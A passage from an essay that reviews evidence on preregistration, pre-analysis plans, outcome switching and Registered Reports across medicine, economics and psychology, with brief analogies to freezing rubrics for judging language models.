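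The letters led to few corrections. The *BMJ* corrected one article, and *Annals* corrected a statement about whether readers could obtain a trial's protocol. Lewis reported in *Journal to Publish Clinical Trial Protocols* that *Annals* had also begun requiring authors to submit protocols for publication alongside their results. *Annals* said it had planned this before the complaints.

The team took between one and seven hours to check each trial. The *New England Journal of Medicine* pointed out that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, but few will spend that long, and those who do may find plans that conflict. For one trial in *Annals*, the team found three different sets of outcomes in two registers and a protocol, all from the same period.

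The trials Kaplan and Irvin studied may have fared better because the institute that funded them was closely involved in many of them. For most of the trials that Goldacre and colleagues examined, journal editors were the last people who could catch a switched outcome, and several editors didn't consider that their job. An AI developer has an easier task in one respect, because software can confirm that a rubric's text stayed the same throughout training, though it can't confirm that the judge interpreted the text the same way.

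### What registration changed in economics

Economists began registering trials later than medical researchers and set looser requirements. The American Economic Association opened a register for randomized trials in 2013, and since January 2018 its journals have required field experiments to be registered there. A pre-analysis plan is optional, and about half of the researchers who register attach one. In psychology, preregistration normally includes a plan. Because economists can register without one, researchers can compare registration alone with registration plus a plan.

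Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) made that comparison in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, using 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles that reported randomized trials in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Of the articles, 83 counted as preregistered, and 44 of those had a pre-analysis plan.

Nobody can see p-hacking directly in a published article, so Brodeur and colleagues looked for traces of it with a caliper test. Suppose an economist finds that a training programme raises weekly income by $48, with a standard error of $25. Dividing the estimate by its standard error gives a z-statistic of 1.92, just short of the 1.96 that corresponds to p = 0.05. The economist then thinks of a reason to exclude two unusual participants. This raises the estimate to $50 and the z-statistic to 2.00, which makes the result significant.

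Honest research sometimes produces a z-statistic of 2.00, so a single one doesn't show manipulation. But across thousands of honest results, about as many should fall just below 1.96 as just above it, because the threshold is only a convention. A caliper test counts the results on each side within a narrow window, such as 1.46 to 2.46. If that window held 100 results from articles with plans and 100 from articles without, honest reporting might leave 52 of each 100 below the threshold and 48 above, because small z-statistics are a little more common than large ones. If the researchers without plans pushed ten of their results above the threshold, they would have 42 below and 58 above. The share of significant results would then be 58% without plans and 48% with them, a difference of 10 percentage points.

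Brodeur and colleagues estimated this difference with a regression so they could control for journal, year and author characteristics. They ran five versions with different controls and windows. A negative number in the table means fewer results just above the threshold, and therefore less sign of p-hacking.

| Comparison | Difference at the 5% threshold | Difference at the 10% threshold |
|---|---|---|
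| Preregistered articles against the rest | −1.8 to −2.9 points | −4.0 to +1.4 points |
| Preregistered with a plan against preregistered without | −7.1 to −14.9 points | −1.2 to +1.3 points |

Registration alone made no detectable difference. The simplest version gave an estimate of −2.0 points with a standard error of 2.7, so the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about 7 points to an increase of about 3. Among preregistered articles, those with a plan had noticeably fewer results just above the 5% threshold, and four of the five estimates were statistically significant. All five estimates come from the same articles, so the four significant ones shouldn't count as separate confirmations. Plans made no difference at the 10% threshold. Brodeur and colleagues think economists care most about the 5% threshold, which would give them less reason to push a result past 10%.

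A second method estimates how much more likely a significant result is to be published than a non-significant one. The ratio was 1.67 for articles without preregistration and 1.65 for those with it, which again suggests that preregistration alone made no difference. Among preregistered articles, the ratio was 1.38 for those with a plan and 2.09 for those without.

By these ratios, articles with a plan did better than unregistered ones, but articles registered without a plan did worse than unregistered ones. Some of the apparent benefit of a plan may therefore come from comparison with an unusually poor group. Similarly, when Brodeur and colleagues repeated the caliper test on the full sample, articles with a plan did better than those registered without one, but not better than unregistered ones. They mention this in a footnote and suggest that differences in who chooses to register could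 explain it. This substantially qualifies their headline finding, because a reader who hears that plans reduce p-hacking will probably assume the comparison is with no registration.

The comparison of articles with and without plans also calls for caution because it was not in Brodeur and colleagues' own plan, and they label it exploratory. They also defined preregistration loosely, counting any trial registered before its end date, by which time researchers might already have seen some data. Requiring registration before the start date would have left only 29 articles, and their results still bunched just above the 5% threshold.

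The benefit may also have been hard to find because economists' randomized trials had relatively little bias. Brodeur and two colleagues had earlier applied the same method to studies that use instrumental variables, a technique for estimating cause and effect without an experiment. In those studies, a significant result was 4.72 times as likely to be published as an insignificant one. Plans might achieve more where there is that much bias, though few researchers write them for instrumental-variable studies.

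### Misconduct that leaves no bump

A caliper test can detect only some kinds of p-hacking. It picks up small adjustments near the threshold, but it can't distinguish them from the effect of editors rejecting results that narrowly miss. It may also not detect when a researcher replaces an outcome that has a z-statistic of 0.5 with one that has a z-statistic of 4. The Oxford team found that researchers in medicine do replace outcomes.

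This may help reconcile two findings about medical trials. Brodeur and colleagues cite an unpublished study by Fang and Humphreys, who found no change in p-values near the significance thresholds after medical journals began requiring registration. Kaplan and Irvin found a sharp drop in the success rate. Both can be right if registration mainly stopped investigators from replacing a failed primary outcome with a better one, because that could change how many trials succeed without much changing the pattern of p-values near the thresholds.

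Brodeur and colleagues read the registrations of economics studies to look for switched outcomes. About a third of the estimates in preregistered articles concerned outcomes that weren't in the registration. In eight articles none of the main estimates had been registered, and in 40 all of them had. Some researchers had named their outcome precisely, while others had written something as broad as "health outcomes", which could cover almost any medical measurement.

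In articles with vague registrations, 74% of the estimates matched a registered outcome, compared with 68% in articles with specific registrations. Vague wording made researchers look more faithful to their plans, so scoring them on how often their estimates matched would have rewarded vagueness.

Having a plan was associated with less bunching, but the caliper test found no clear sign of more p-hacking at the 5% threshold where the outcome in the register was vaguely worded. The evidence that detail matters is therefore mixed. A plan may help because it fixes the statistical analysis as well as the outcome, or the people who write plans may be more careful.

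Preregistered articles did contain more results, about 59 test statistics each compared with 48 in the others (p = 0.050). This may be because registration made it harder to leave out failures, or because people with larger studies were more inclined to register.

### If every economist had to write a plan

The researchers in this sample chose whether to attach a plan, so a plan may be a sign of careful work rather than its cause. Adjusting for the researchers' careers and institutions doesn't solve this, because neither measures how careful they are. One measurable difference is that, among those who preregistered, researchers with doctorates from top institutions were less likely to provide a plan, which is some evidence against the idea that plans are just a mark of prestige.

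Brodeur and colleagues warn that the association might not survive if journals made plans compulsory, which they present as a version of Goodhart's law. While plans are optional, readers can infer something about an author from the choice to attach one. Under a mandate, researchers who would rather not commit to a plan would also have to attach one, and they could make it as loose as the rules allow. The average plan would then be a weaker predictor of the quality of the work, even if every careful researcher kept writing the same plan as before.

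The existing registration requirement is a partial test of how a mandate works. Only 35% of the test statistics in the association's journals came from articles that counted as preregistered. Some of the others were presumably submitted before the rule took effect, but an author could also satisfy the rule, and have a registration number to print in the article, by registering after the trial had ended. Brodeur and colleagues worry that such late registration could do harm if readers trust the number without knowing how little the researchers committed to.

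They still recommend making a plan compulsory, with a minimum standard of detail and a check against the finished article. Their warning is about rules that require only that a plan exist, which are easy to satisfy without giving anything up. It applies less when somebody reads the plan.

### How much detail is enough

The minimum standard is hard to set because a researcher can write a long plan and still leave the important choices open. *Pre-Analysis Plans: An Early Stocktaking* (Ofosu and Posner, 2021) examined 195 plans that researchers in politics and economics had registered between 2011 and 2016. It counted a plan's main variables as clearly defined if two hypothetical programmers, given the plan, could both have prepared the data without asking questions and would have gotten the same answer.

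| What the researchers had to specify | Share that did so clearly |
|---|---|
| The treatment or main explanatory variable | 93% |
| The main outcome variable | 77% |
| The statistical model | 68% |
| How to calculate standard errors | 37% |
| What to do about missing data or dropouts | 25% |
| What to do about chance imbalances between groups | 20% |
| What to do if participants didn't follow their assigned treatment | 13% |
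| What to do about outliers | 8% |

Researchers were good at describing the study they hoped to run but much worse at saying how they would handle problems. Decisions about problems are the ones they are most likely to make after seeing the data. Ofosu and Posner acknowledge that planning for every contingency would take an enormous amount of work. A laboratory can reduce that work by adopting standard procedures for common problems and citing them in each plan, but only 3% of these plans cited such procedures.

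Researchers whose plans included rules for missing data, outliers or participants who ignored their assignment followed those rules in every published paper. Few plans contained such rules, and the researchers who wrote them may also have been more likely to follow them. Still, the result suggests that leaving rules out of plans was a bigger problem here than failing to follow them.

Ofosu and Posner judged that 90% of the plans stated clear hypotheses. Only 34% listed five or fewer, and 18% listed between 11 and 20. Listing twenty hypotheses in advance lets readers see that there were twenty tests, provided the article reports them all, but it doesn't lower the chance of a false positive. If the treatment does nothing and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false positive is 64% at the 5% significance level.

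Registration forms can get more detail from researchers by asking for it. Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, compared two forms on the Open Science Framework, a website where researchers in many fields register studies. One left the content largely to the researcher, while the other had 26 questions with detailed instructions. The team scored 53 plans from the open form and 52 from the structured one on 29 researcher degrees of freedom, giving each a score from 0 if the plan left the choice entirely open to 3 if it fixed the choice and explicitly ruled out alternatives. For example, a plan scored 2 on outliers if another researcher could tell both what counted as an outlier and how to treat it.

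The median score was 0.57 for the open form and 0.81 for the structured one. By the usual conventions this is a large difference, and a random structured plan would be much more likely to outscore a random open-form plan than the reverse. But both medians are close to the bottom of the scale, and the best of the 105 plans scored only 1.47.

The structured form helped most where it asked about a specific decision. It asked researchers which criteria they would use to draw conclusions, such as a significance level, and only 2% left this entirely open, compared with 85% of those using the open form. It also asked about missing data, which 29% left entirely open, compared with 81% on the open form. It didn't ask about software or estimation methods, and 90% left these entirely open, only slightly better than the 96% on the open form.

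The scores are low partly because the standard was strict. On several items, a plan scored zero unless it explicitly promised that, for example, no other outcome would appear among the main results. Many researchers would think naming one outcome already implied this. Bakker and colleagues reply that silence about outliers could mean the researcher will keep them all or will decide later.

It's also hard to tell how much the questions themselves raised the scores, because researchers chose their own form. The structured form belonged to a competition with $1,000 prizes, in which reviewers checked entries for completeness, so the higher scores could also reflect the reviewers, the money or the people the competition attracted. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, criticised a different comparison of templates on similar grounds, because most of one group came from plans already selected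 for being informative. The pattern across individual questions is better evidence that the questions helped than the overall gap is. It's hard to see why more careful people would be so much better at the items the form asked about but no better at choosing software.

In Bakker and colleagues' study, two scorers independently counted the hypotheses in each plan and agreed on the number only 14% of the time. This is compatible with Ofosu and Posner's finding that 90% of plans had clear hypotheses, because they asked only whether a hypothesis linked two variables and stated a direction. A sentence can do both and still leave readers unsure how many predictions it contains.

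### Plans written as code

Röseler (2025) argues in *Preregistrations without Code do not Prevent P-Hacking* that a plan written in prose can't fully prevent p-hacking, even for an analysis as simple as a correlation, and that researchers therefore have to register their analysis code as well.

A simple plan can leave the researcher several choices. Suppose a researcher registers the sentence "We will test whether hours of sleep correlate with exam marks." The researcher could correlate the raw numbers or their ranks, drop students who skipped a question or estimate the missing answers, and keep or exclude a student who reported sleeping twenty hours a night. These three choices allow eight analyses, all consistent with the registered sentence. The results would usually be similar, but if the correlation is near the significance threshold, one of the eight may well be significant when the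 others are not.

Code settles these questions because a computer can't run an ambiguous instruction. It also makes deviations easy to find, since anyone can compare the registered script with the final one. A script can still fail when the data arrive in an unexpected form, and the researcher will then have to change it. It also can't control how the data were collected, such as who took part or how an interviewer recorded an answer.

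Code can also check some criteria in a fixed rubric, such as a word limit, but a judge still has to interpret a criterion such as whether medical advice is clear.

### Who checks the plans now

The practice has spread quickly, although these questions about detail remain open. Imai, Toussaert and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics*, searched 19 leading economics journals for preregistered experiments and found seven articles from 2017 and at least 179 from 2023. They also surveyed 519 researchers in experimental economics, 86% of whom had preregistered at least one study.

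The respondents' main reasons for registering were to signal credibility and to meet journals' requirements. The signal seems to work, because respondents found a significant result more believable if it came from a preregistered test. They agreed that a registration should include clear hypotheses and the amount of data to be collected, but disagreed about how comprehensive it should be. Over three-quarters wanted professional associations to issue guidelines, but fewer than a quarter wanted preregistration to be mandatory.

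By the respondents' own account, checking is better than what the Oxford team found in medicine. When reviewing an article, 70% said they looked at the registration at least some of the time, though they disagreed about whose responsibility this was. Checking only some of the time may miss an undisclosed change of method, which a reviewer will notice only by comparing the plan with the article.

Most respondents thought researchers should be free to deviate from a plan as much as they like if they document and justify the changes. This is close to CONSORT's rule for medicine, and it preserves most of the benefit of learning from the data. But it depends on researchers reporting their changes. Among the papers that Ofosu and Posner compared with their plans, 14 used a different statistical model from the one registered, and the change was disclosed in only one of them.

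## Preregistered psychology studies and how their plans were evaded

Psychologists who preregister a study normally include an analysis plan, which economists often leave out. If registration works because of the plan, preregistered psychology studies should look clearly better than the rest of the field. Olmo van den Akker of Tilburg University and colleagues tested this in two projects. One compared preregistrations with the resulting papers, and the other compared preregistered studies with similar studies that had no plan.

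*The potential of preregistration in psychology* (van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) examined whether 300 preregistered studies could be run from their plans alone, and whether the published papers matched those plans. Plans often lacked details of the method, and papers frequently departed from them without disclosure, mainly in data collection, the statistical model and the exclusion of participants. Researchers were clearer about how they would define and measure their variables, and followed those parts of the plan more closely. More comprehensive registration forms tended to produce more usable plans, but the team found no sign that plans or adherence to them had improved over time.

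The finding about missing detail depends on a strict way of scoring. Simonsohn (2024), in *A Hidden Confound in a Psych Methods Pre‑registrations Critique*, points out that a plan got no credit for details it took from another paper, even if the study was a replication of that paper. Plans also lost marks for not stating a significance level, although nearly every psychologist uses 5%. The lowest-scoring plan among those written on AsPredicted, a short form, scored the equivalent of 8 out of 100, yet it named a hypothesis, one outcome, two conditions, an analysis and a target of 130 participants. Simonsohn reckons that these details are enough to block all four of the choices that raised the false-positive rate to 60.7% in the *False-Positive Psychology* simulation. The plan leaves open which participants to exclude.

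Simonsohn co-wrote that paper and helped design AsPredicted, so he is not neutral about the form, but anyone can check the example. He also prefers short plans because a plan is useful only if people read it alongside the paper, and the van den Akker team's own preregistration ran to 6,247 words. None of this affects the finding about undisclosed deviations, and a plan that fixes five choices helps only if the researchers follow it or say that they didn't.

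### Similar results with and without a plan

Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, matched 193 of the preregistered studies with 193 that were not preregistered. The studies in each pair came from the same year and shared many references, so the two groups covered similar topics. The team left out Registered Reports to test preregistration alone.

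| | Preregistered | Not preregistered |
|---|---|---|
| Positive results | 69% | 68% |
| Average effect size (as a correlation) | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Studies that calculated how many participants they needed | 55% | 23% |
| Mean sample size | 960 | 537 |
| Median sample size | 216 | 116 |

The team had expected fewer positive results and smaller effects in the preregistered studies, because p-hacking inflates both. Neither difference was statistically significant, but the preregistered studies had significantly larger samples.

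A null result like this can rule out a very large effect of preregistration, but not a moderate one. The 99% confidence interval is compatible with preregistration changing the share of positive results from 68% to anywhere between about 55% and about 79%.

The similar share of positive results in studies with and without plans also doesn't show that p-hacking continued as before, because that share includes both true and false findings. Suppose half of all hypotheses are true. Researchers without a plan use small samples that detect 50% of the true effects, and they p-hack enough to get positive results for 30% of the false hypotheses. Researchers with a plan use larger samples that detect 75% of the true effects, and they get positive results for only 5% of the false hypotheses. Both groups report positive results 40% of the time, but more than a third of those results are false in the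 group without plans, compared with one in sixteen in the group with plans. When van den Akker's team adjusted for sample size, the real groups still had similar shares of positive results. This is evidence against the idea that larger samples hid a drop in p-hacking, although sample size is only a rough guide to a study's chance of detecting an effect.

The counting method may matter more. In preregistered papers, the team counted only results that matched a registered hypothesis. Papers that weren't preregistered rarely make clear which tests were planned, so there the team counted every result except preliminary checks and tests labelled as exploratory. The team thinks including minor results lowered the figure for these papers, which could hide a real difference. It also had to drop preregistered studies if it couldn't find a result for any registered hypothesis in the paper. If researchers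 tend to leave out failed hypotheses, the remaining ones will look unusually successful.

As expected, Schäfer and Schwarz (2019), in *The Meaningfulness of Effect Sizes in Psychological Research*, found fewer positive results in preregistered articles than in others (64% and 79%) and smaller median effect sizes (0.16 and 0.36). Their preregistered group included Registered Reports, which could explain some of the gap in positive results but not much of the gap in effect sizes, because ordinary preregistered articles had effects nearly as small as those in Registered Reports (0.22 and 0.18). But they drew their comparison group at random from 90 journals across psychology. If preregistration caught on first in areas where effects are small, some of the difference would have existed without it.

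The matched comparison is therefore the better test of a plan on its own, but its counting method favours a null result. In both studies, researchers also chose whether to preregister. Maziarz quotes the psychologist Daniël Lakens, who thinks it is too early to test whether preregistration reduces bias while so many plans are vague and deviations are so common. That is a fair defence of the idea, but readers have to judge papers by preregistration as researchers practise it.

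### Changes that papers don't mention

Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, examined every article that *Psychological Science* published with a preregistration badge between February 2015 and November 2017. The 23 articles had 38 plans. The team set aside four plans because it wasn't clear which document was the final version, and seven because they lacked basic details, usually the statistical analysis. Of the remaining 27 studies, two followed their plans completely and one disclosed every deviation. The other 24 each had at least one deviation that the article didn't fully disclose.

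| Part of the plan | No deviation | Deviation fully disclosed | Deviation not fully disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample size | 16 | 6 | 5 |
| Exclusion criteria | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| Statistical analysis | 9 | 5 | 13 |

Researchers most often made undisclosed changes to their plans for whom to exclude and how to analyse the results, both of which they can decide after seeing the data. Fourteen studies reported unplanned analyses, and only three of those studies identified all such analyses as additions.

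Some of these deviations were trivial. Several authors told Claesen and colleagues that they hadn't mentioned removing duplicate IP addresses because everyone does it, and differences in sample size were often small. Journal reviewers had suggested other changes. Claesen and colleagues didn't measure whether the deviations affected the results, and they say that a deviation is not evidence of p-hacking. Their counts are probably accurate, though, because they sent their ratings to the studies' authors and corrected 14 of the 162 after hearing back.

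The studies also come from the first years of preregistration in psychology. Claesen and colleagues cite a later review of 20 gambling studies, which found undisclosed deviations in 65% of them and some improvement between 2017 and 2020. Van den Akker and colleagues found no such improvement in their much larger sample.

### Vague plans and missing hypotheses

When Claesen and colleagues couldn't tell whether a study had departed from its plan, they recorded no deviation, so a vague plan made a study less likely to be counted as deviating, as it did in economics. A rubric criterion such as "gives enough detail" has the same effect, since nobody can show that a judge has departed from it.

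*its ariely time* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, describes the vague plan for a paper by Peer and three colleagues about whether pledges make people more honest. Their first experiment had six conditions, four of them with different pledges. The plan didn't make clear which conditions they would compare, how many comparisons they would make or how they would summarise them. It also listed "ANOVA and/or regressions" as the method for examining age and gender. The paper reported a significant reduction in cheating for one of the four pledges. Its abstract correctly described the study as preregistered, but the paper left out several registered analyses, including a test of how many people had cheated almost as much as they could.

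Researchers sometimes leave gaps in their plans by accident. Maziarz cites a study by van Drimmelen and colleagues, who watched medical researchers conduct a registered trial in the Netherlands. The medical researchers made some decisions without considering any alternative, so they could hardly have written rules for those decisions in advance.

Researchers may leave even a clearly stated hypothesis out of the paper. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compared 459 preregistrations with the published articles. In 52% of the studies, the article omitted a registered hypothesis, and in 57% it included an unregistered one. If researchers register ten hypotheses and write up only the one that succeeded, its p-value will look like the result of a single test.

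Bakker and colleagues found that people reading the same plan often disagree about how many hypotheses it contains, so the figures for missing and added hypotheses are less reliable than they look. Miscounting is less likely to explain the 18% of studies in which a hypothesis changed direction, for example from predicting an increase to predicting a decrease.

*The Uptake of Preregistration* counted 134 preregistered sports science articles that stated a hypothesis. In 80 of them, the preregistration contained no hypothesis, and in another 13 it contained a different one. These researchers may have had the published hypothesis in mind from the start, but their preregistrations can't show that.

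### Late plans and unpublished studies

A time stamp shows when researchers filed a plan, but not when they first looked at the data. That makes it very hard to catch anyone registering after the results are known. Claesen and colleagues wanted to record which plans dated from during or after data collection, but couldn't do so reliably. For one study, they found the latest version of the plan only in the article's supplementary material, apparently without a time stamp, so a reader couldn't tell whether it came before the results. They recommend that authors state when data collection began. Most of the economics trials that Brodeur and colleagues counted as preregistered were registered after the trial had begun, when the researchers could already have seen some results.

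Researchers can also register several studies and publish only the ones that work. Every published study would then match its plan, and readers would have no reason to suspect that others existed. Ensinck and Lakens (2023) estimate that nearly half of the studies registered on the Open Science Framework remain unpublished. Some presumably ran out of money or participants, so the figure doesn't measure how many researchers hid a failure. Simonsohn describes a partial remedy at AsPredicted, which now links the plans when researchers register similar studies within days of each other. Anyone who opens one plan can then find the rest, but the links won't reveal a series of attempts spread over several months.

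### Searching before filing the plan

Researchers can follow a detailed plan exactly and still bias the result through their choice of plan. Maziarz uses the term "pre-hacking" for preregistered p-hacking, in which researchers choose a design or analysis because they expect it to give a publishable result. For example, a company testing an older antihistamine that causes a dry mouth could compare it with a placebo that has the same side effect or with a plain sugar pill. The drug will probably look more effective against the sugar pill, because patients who notice a side effect may assume that they are getting the real drug and report feeling better. Similarly, an analyst who expects a few participants to respond dramatically can register a method that gives extreme values more weight.

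Maziarz is mainly concerned with what happens across a field. Journals prefer to publish new results, so each team has a reason to register a design slightly different from those already in print. Each team runs one honest test, but together they try many designs. Even if every team used the same design, twenty tests of a useless treatment would be expected to produce one false positive at the 5% level. Differences between designs make conflicting results more likely. Maziarz cites an analysis of 19 social science projects in which variation in design affected results about as much as variation in analysis.

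Maziarz doesn't estimate how often researchers pre-hack, and some of the examples could equally be called good science. Early trials of trastuzumab, a breast cancer drug, enrolled only patients whose tumours had a particular biomarker and found large benefits. A later trial in patients who tested negative for the biomarker found no significant benefit. Choosing patients who are likely to respond is sensible if doctors prescribe the drug to similar patients. It becomes misleading if people apply the result to everyone, or if the researchers privately tried several groups and didn't report them.

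A developer could pre-hack a rubric by trying ten drafts on a model's answers and freezing the one that makes a planned training method look best. The file's date would still correctly show that the rubric existed before training began.

### The retracted paper on replicability

In 2023, Protzko and 16 colleagues published "High replicability of newly discovered social-behavioural findings is achievable" in *Nature Human Behaviour*. Four laboratories had tested 16 new effects and then tried to replicate them, and 86% of the replications succeeded. The paper credited four practices: tests designed to confirm a stated prediction, large samples, preregistration and openness about methods. One author, Brian Nosek, was the executive director of the Center for Open Science, which promotes these practices. In *The reforms are working*, the center presented the paper as a proof of concept that these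 practices can improve replicability.

The rate looks high, since *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* found that only 49% of 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018 replicated. But Protzko and colleagues had no comparison group of laboratories working without the four practices. According to *More on possibly rigor-enhancing practices in quantitative psychology research* (2023), Bak-Coleman and Devezer objected that an observational design couldn't show that the practices had caused the high rate.

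The critics also found that the main analysis had not been preregistered, although the paper stated that all analyses had been, for both the individual studies and the project as a whole. Jessica (2023), a computer scientist, went through the project's public files in a post on the same statistics blog, *of course its preregistered just give me a sec*. A 2018 plan described an analysis that ended up in the appendix, and a 2019 plan listed exploratory analyses that weren't in the paper. The files containing the main results appeared about a year later.

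The 2018 plan was about a different question. In their published critique, *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, Bak-Coleman and Devezer explain that the project set out to test whether studying an effect makes it shrink in later studies. One of the project's authors had proposed this "decline effect". The data didn't support it, and the paper put most of the null results in its supplement and focused on replicability instead.

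The authors had not registered a definition of replicability, so they could choose one after seeing the data. They counted a replication as successful if it was significant in the predicted direction, even if it conflicted with the earlier confirmatory study by finding an effect where that study had found none. They also included laboratories' replications of their own findings, and counted repeated replications of the same effect separately, so one robust effect could contribute several successes. Each choice is defensible, but Bak-Coleman and Devezer point out that earlier studies had measured replicability differently, which makes the 86% hard to compare with those studies' results.

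The journal retracted the paper in 2024 after an investigation of more than seven months. Jessica (2024), a reviewer in that investigation, quotes the retraction notice in *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*. Besides the missing preregistration, the notice cites "selection of outcome measures and analyses with knowledge of the data" and incomplete reporting. The paper also claimed that its pilot studies were preregistered, but Jessica found preregistrations for only a handful of them.

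When Bak-Coleman and Devezer first asked about the missing plan, the authors replied that it might be somewhere in their documentation. They didn't contest the retraction and treated the false claim as an embarrassing mistake, but they disputed at least some of the other objections. The editors left open the possibility of a new paper. One critic rejected the authors' account, arguing that the paper had obscured the project's purpose. Readers of the blog partly defended the authors, pointing out that the journal had published the paper even though its reviewers had raised several of the problems, and that many other papers have similar flaws and nobody retracts them.

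A mistake is plausible, because the team had registered a plan for the project and each of the 17 authors may have assumed that someone else had checked what it covered. That doesn't explain why the null results on the original question received so little attention. None of the concerns in the notice is about false data, so the effects may replicate as well as the paper reported. But the team couldn't support its claims that it had planned this test and that its methods explained the result.

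### Deviations that improve a study

Departing from a plan can make a study better. According to Maziarz's summary, Lakens accepts a deviation if it makes the conclusion more valid, for instance when the plan contained a mistake or the data violate an assumption of the planned test. Claesen and colleagues agree that following a flawed plan would be bad statistical judgement.

They also found good examples of how to depart from a plan. In one study, the researchers excluded four people whom the plan would have kept, because those people had clearly not followed the instructions. The researchers disclosed this in the article and reported that including the four didn't change any of the results. The matched comparison of 193 studies also departed from its plan, which was to count every registered hypothesis. The team realised that predictions of no effect made the comparison unfair, so they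 removed those predictions and published the results with and without them, which were almost identical.

Reporting both analyses partly answers an objection from Rubin, who argues that a plan can't show how severely a study tested its hypothesis if researchers are allowed to deviate from it. The deviation hardly matters if the two analyses agree, and if they disagree, readers at least know that they have to decide whether the reason for the change is convincing.

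Readers can use a public plan to find deviations that researchers don't disclose. After the blog post on honesty pledges appeared, Peer and colleagues published a correction explaining how they had deviated from their plan. The journal's checklist had already required authors to report every deviation, but for the first experiment the paper mentioned only a small error in the plan about the number of puzzles. The blogger considers detection by readers the least of ten possible benefits of preregistration, though better than nothing. Bak-Coleman and Devezer also used public files to show that the replicability paper's main analysis had no plan. In both cases, someone outside the journal chose to read the documents and found the problem after publication.

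## Registered Reports and the parapsychology registries

A researcher who has preregistered a study still has to persuade a journal to publish it, and a null result makes that harder. With a Registered Report, the journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the article before the results exist. It reviews the article again once the results are in, but it can't reject the article on the grounds that the hypothesis failed.

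Suppose an article is worth $V$ to a researcher, and a journal accepts significant results with probability $s$ and null results with probability $n$. Turning a null result into a significant one is then worth $(s-n)V$. An ordinary plan makes this harder to do without anyone noticing, but the reward for doing it stays the same. Acceptance before the results makes $s$ and $n$ equal, so the reward falls to zero. (A language model in training can't have the same protection, because its reward depends on how its answers turn out.)

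Researchers have other reasons to want a positive result, such as attachment to a theory or the prospect of more citations. O'Mahony (2023), in *Comparative Analysis of Registered Reports and the Standard Research Literature*, found that articles with more supported hypotheses received more citations, among both Registered Reports and standard articles. Registered Reports therefore weaken the motive for bias but don't remove it.

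### How often hypotheses ought to succeed

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 Registered Reports in psychology and in a random sample of 152 standard articles that tested hypotheses. The data supported 44% of these hypotheses in the Registered Reports and 96% in the standard articles.

Simple arithmetic gives an idea of which figure is closer to what honest research would produce. Let $p$ be the share of tested hypotheses that are true. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect that exists, and at the usual threshold a false hypothesis has a 5% chance of coming out significant. The expected share of positive results is

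$$p \times \text{power} + (1-p) \times 0.05.$$

| Share of hypotheses that are true | Positive results at 50% power | Positive results at 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 16% | 26% |
| 46% | 26% | 44% |
| 75% | 39% | 69% |
| 100% | 50% | 90% |

If the Registered Reports had 90% power, a demanding standard, their 44% implies that about 46% of the hypotheses were true. No value of $p$ gives 96% at that power, because even if every hypothesis were true, one study in ten would miss its effect. To reach 96% honestly, psychologists would need at least 96% power, and even with perfect power, about 96% of their hypotheses would have to be true.

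P-hacking alone is also unlikely to explain the figure. Suppose 46% of the hypotheses in standard articles were true, researchers detected every one of those effects, and they got positive results for 60.7% of the false hypotheses, the rate in the *False-Positive Psychology* simulation with all four choices open. They would then report positive results 79% of the time. Selective publication alone could explain the figure, but if the honest rate was 44% and every positive result was published, only about one null result in thirty could have been published. Researchers can also rewrite the hypothesis to match the data, which lets them count any clear result as a success. Probably all of these practices contributed. Registered Reports restrict all of them, so comparing the two formats can't separate their effects.

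### Replications and risky hypotheses

Scheel and colleagues didn't assign researchers to formats, and the two groups of articles differed. O'Mahony reports that about 58% of their Registered Reports were replications, compared with under 3% of the standard articles. Replications explain little of the gap in positive results, even though teams that repeat a study often doubt the original finding and could be expected to report more failures. The positive rate in the Registered Reports stayed between 43% and 50% with or without replications.

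The journals also differed. Only three published both kinds of article in this sample, and journals that offer Registered Reports may have stricter rules for everything they print. Scheel and colleagues found the standard articles by searching for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis", which not every author uses. They also raised the possibility that standard articles present a successful hypothesis first, while Registered Reports follow the order in their plan.

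O'Mahony addressed several of these problems by matching each of 170 Registered Reports in psychology, health and related fields to two standard articles from the same journal and period, with as similar a topic and design as possible, and by counting every hypothesis instead of only the first. Of all these articles, 381 had at least one hypothesis to count.

| Average share of an article's hypotheses | Registered Reports | Standard articles |
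|---|---|---|
| Fully supported | 35% | 62% |
| Fully or partly supported | 46% | 78% |
| Not supported | 51% | 17% |

O'Mahony considers these results closely aligned with the earlier ones. That is true of the Registered Reports, but the rate for standard articles is 62%, well below 96%, and this matters for the argument from arithmetic. At 90% power, honest researchers would report a rate of 62% if about two-thirds of their hypotheses were true. By the same calculation, about 35% of the hypotheses in the Registered Reports were true. So the matched figures don't rule out that both groups of researchers were honest and that the Registered Reports tested less likely ideas. This explanation is harder to believe because many standard studies have much less than 90% power, but it is no longer impossible.

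There is good reason to expect riskier hypotheses in Registered Reports, since publication doesn't depend on the hypothesis being right. If researchers did take more risks, the format changed research, perhaps for the better, but a lower success rate wouldn't measure a reduction in bias. Matching on topic doesn't solve this, because two studies of the same question can differ greatly in how surprising their predictions are. O'Mahony's groups also still differed in how often they included a direct replication of another team's work (28% against 3%).

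Experimenters often include a manipulation check, which tests whether the treatment had its intended immediate effect, such as whether a sad film made people sad. O'Mahony found that, among articles that reported such checks, the average share passed was 77% in Registered Reports and 95% in standard articles. Testing a bolder hypothesis about how sadness affects memory wouldn't obviously make the film less likely to sadden people. Selective reporting explains the difference more easily, because researchers can leave a failed check out of a standard article or not publish the study at all. However, only 57 Registered Reports and 62 standard articles had any checks, and O'Mahony found the checks hard to identify.

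The coders knew which format they were reading, and O'Mahony judged the work unsuitable for preregistration because the coding rules had to develop along the way. The coding could therefore have drifted in the same way that Shankar and colleagues saw when people graded a language model's outputs. O'Mahony partly guarded against this by having others check the coding.

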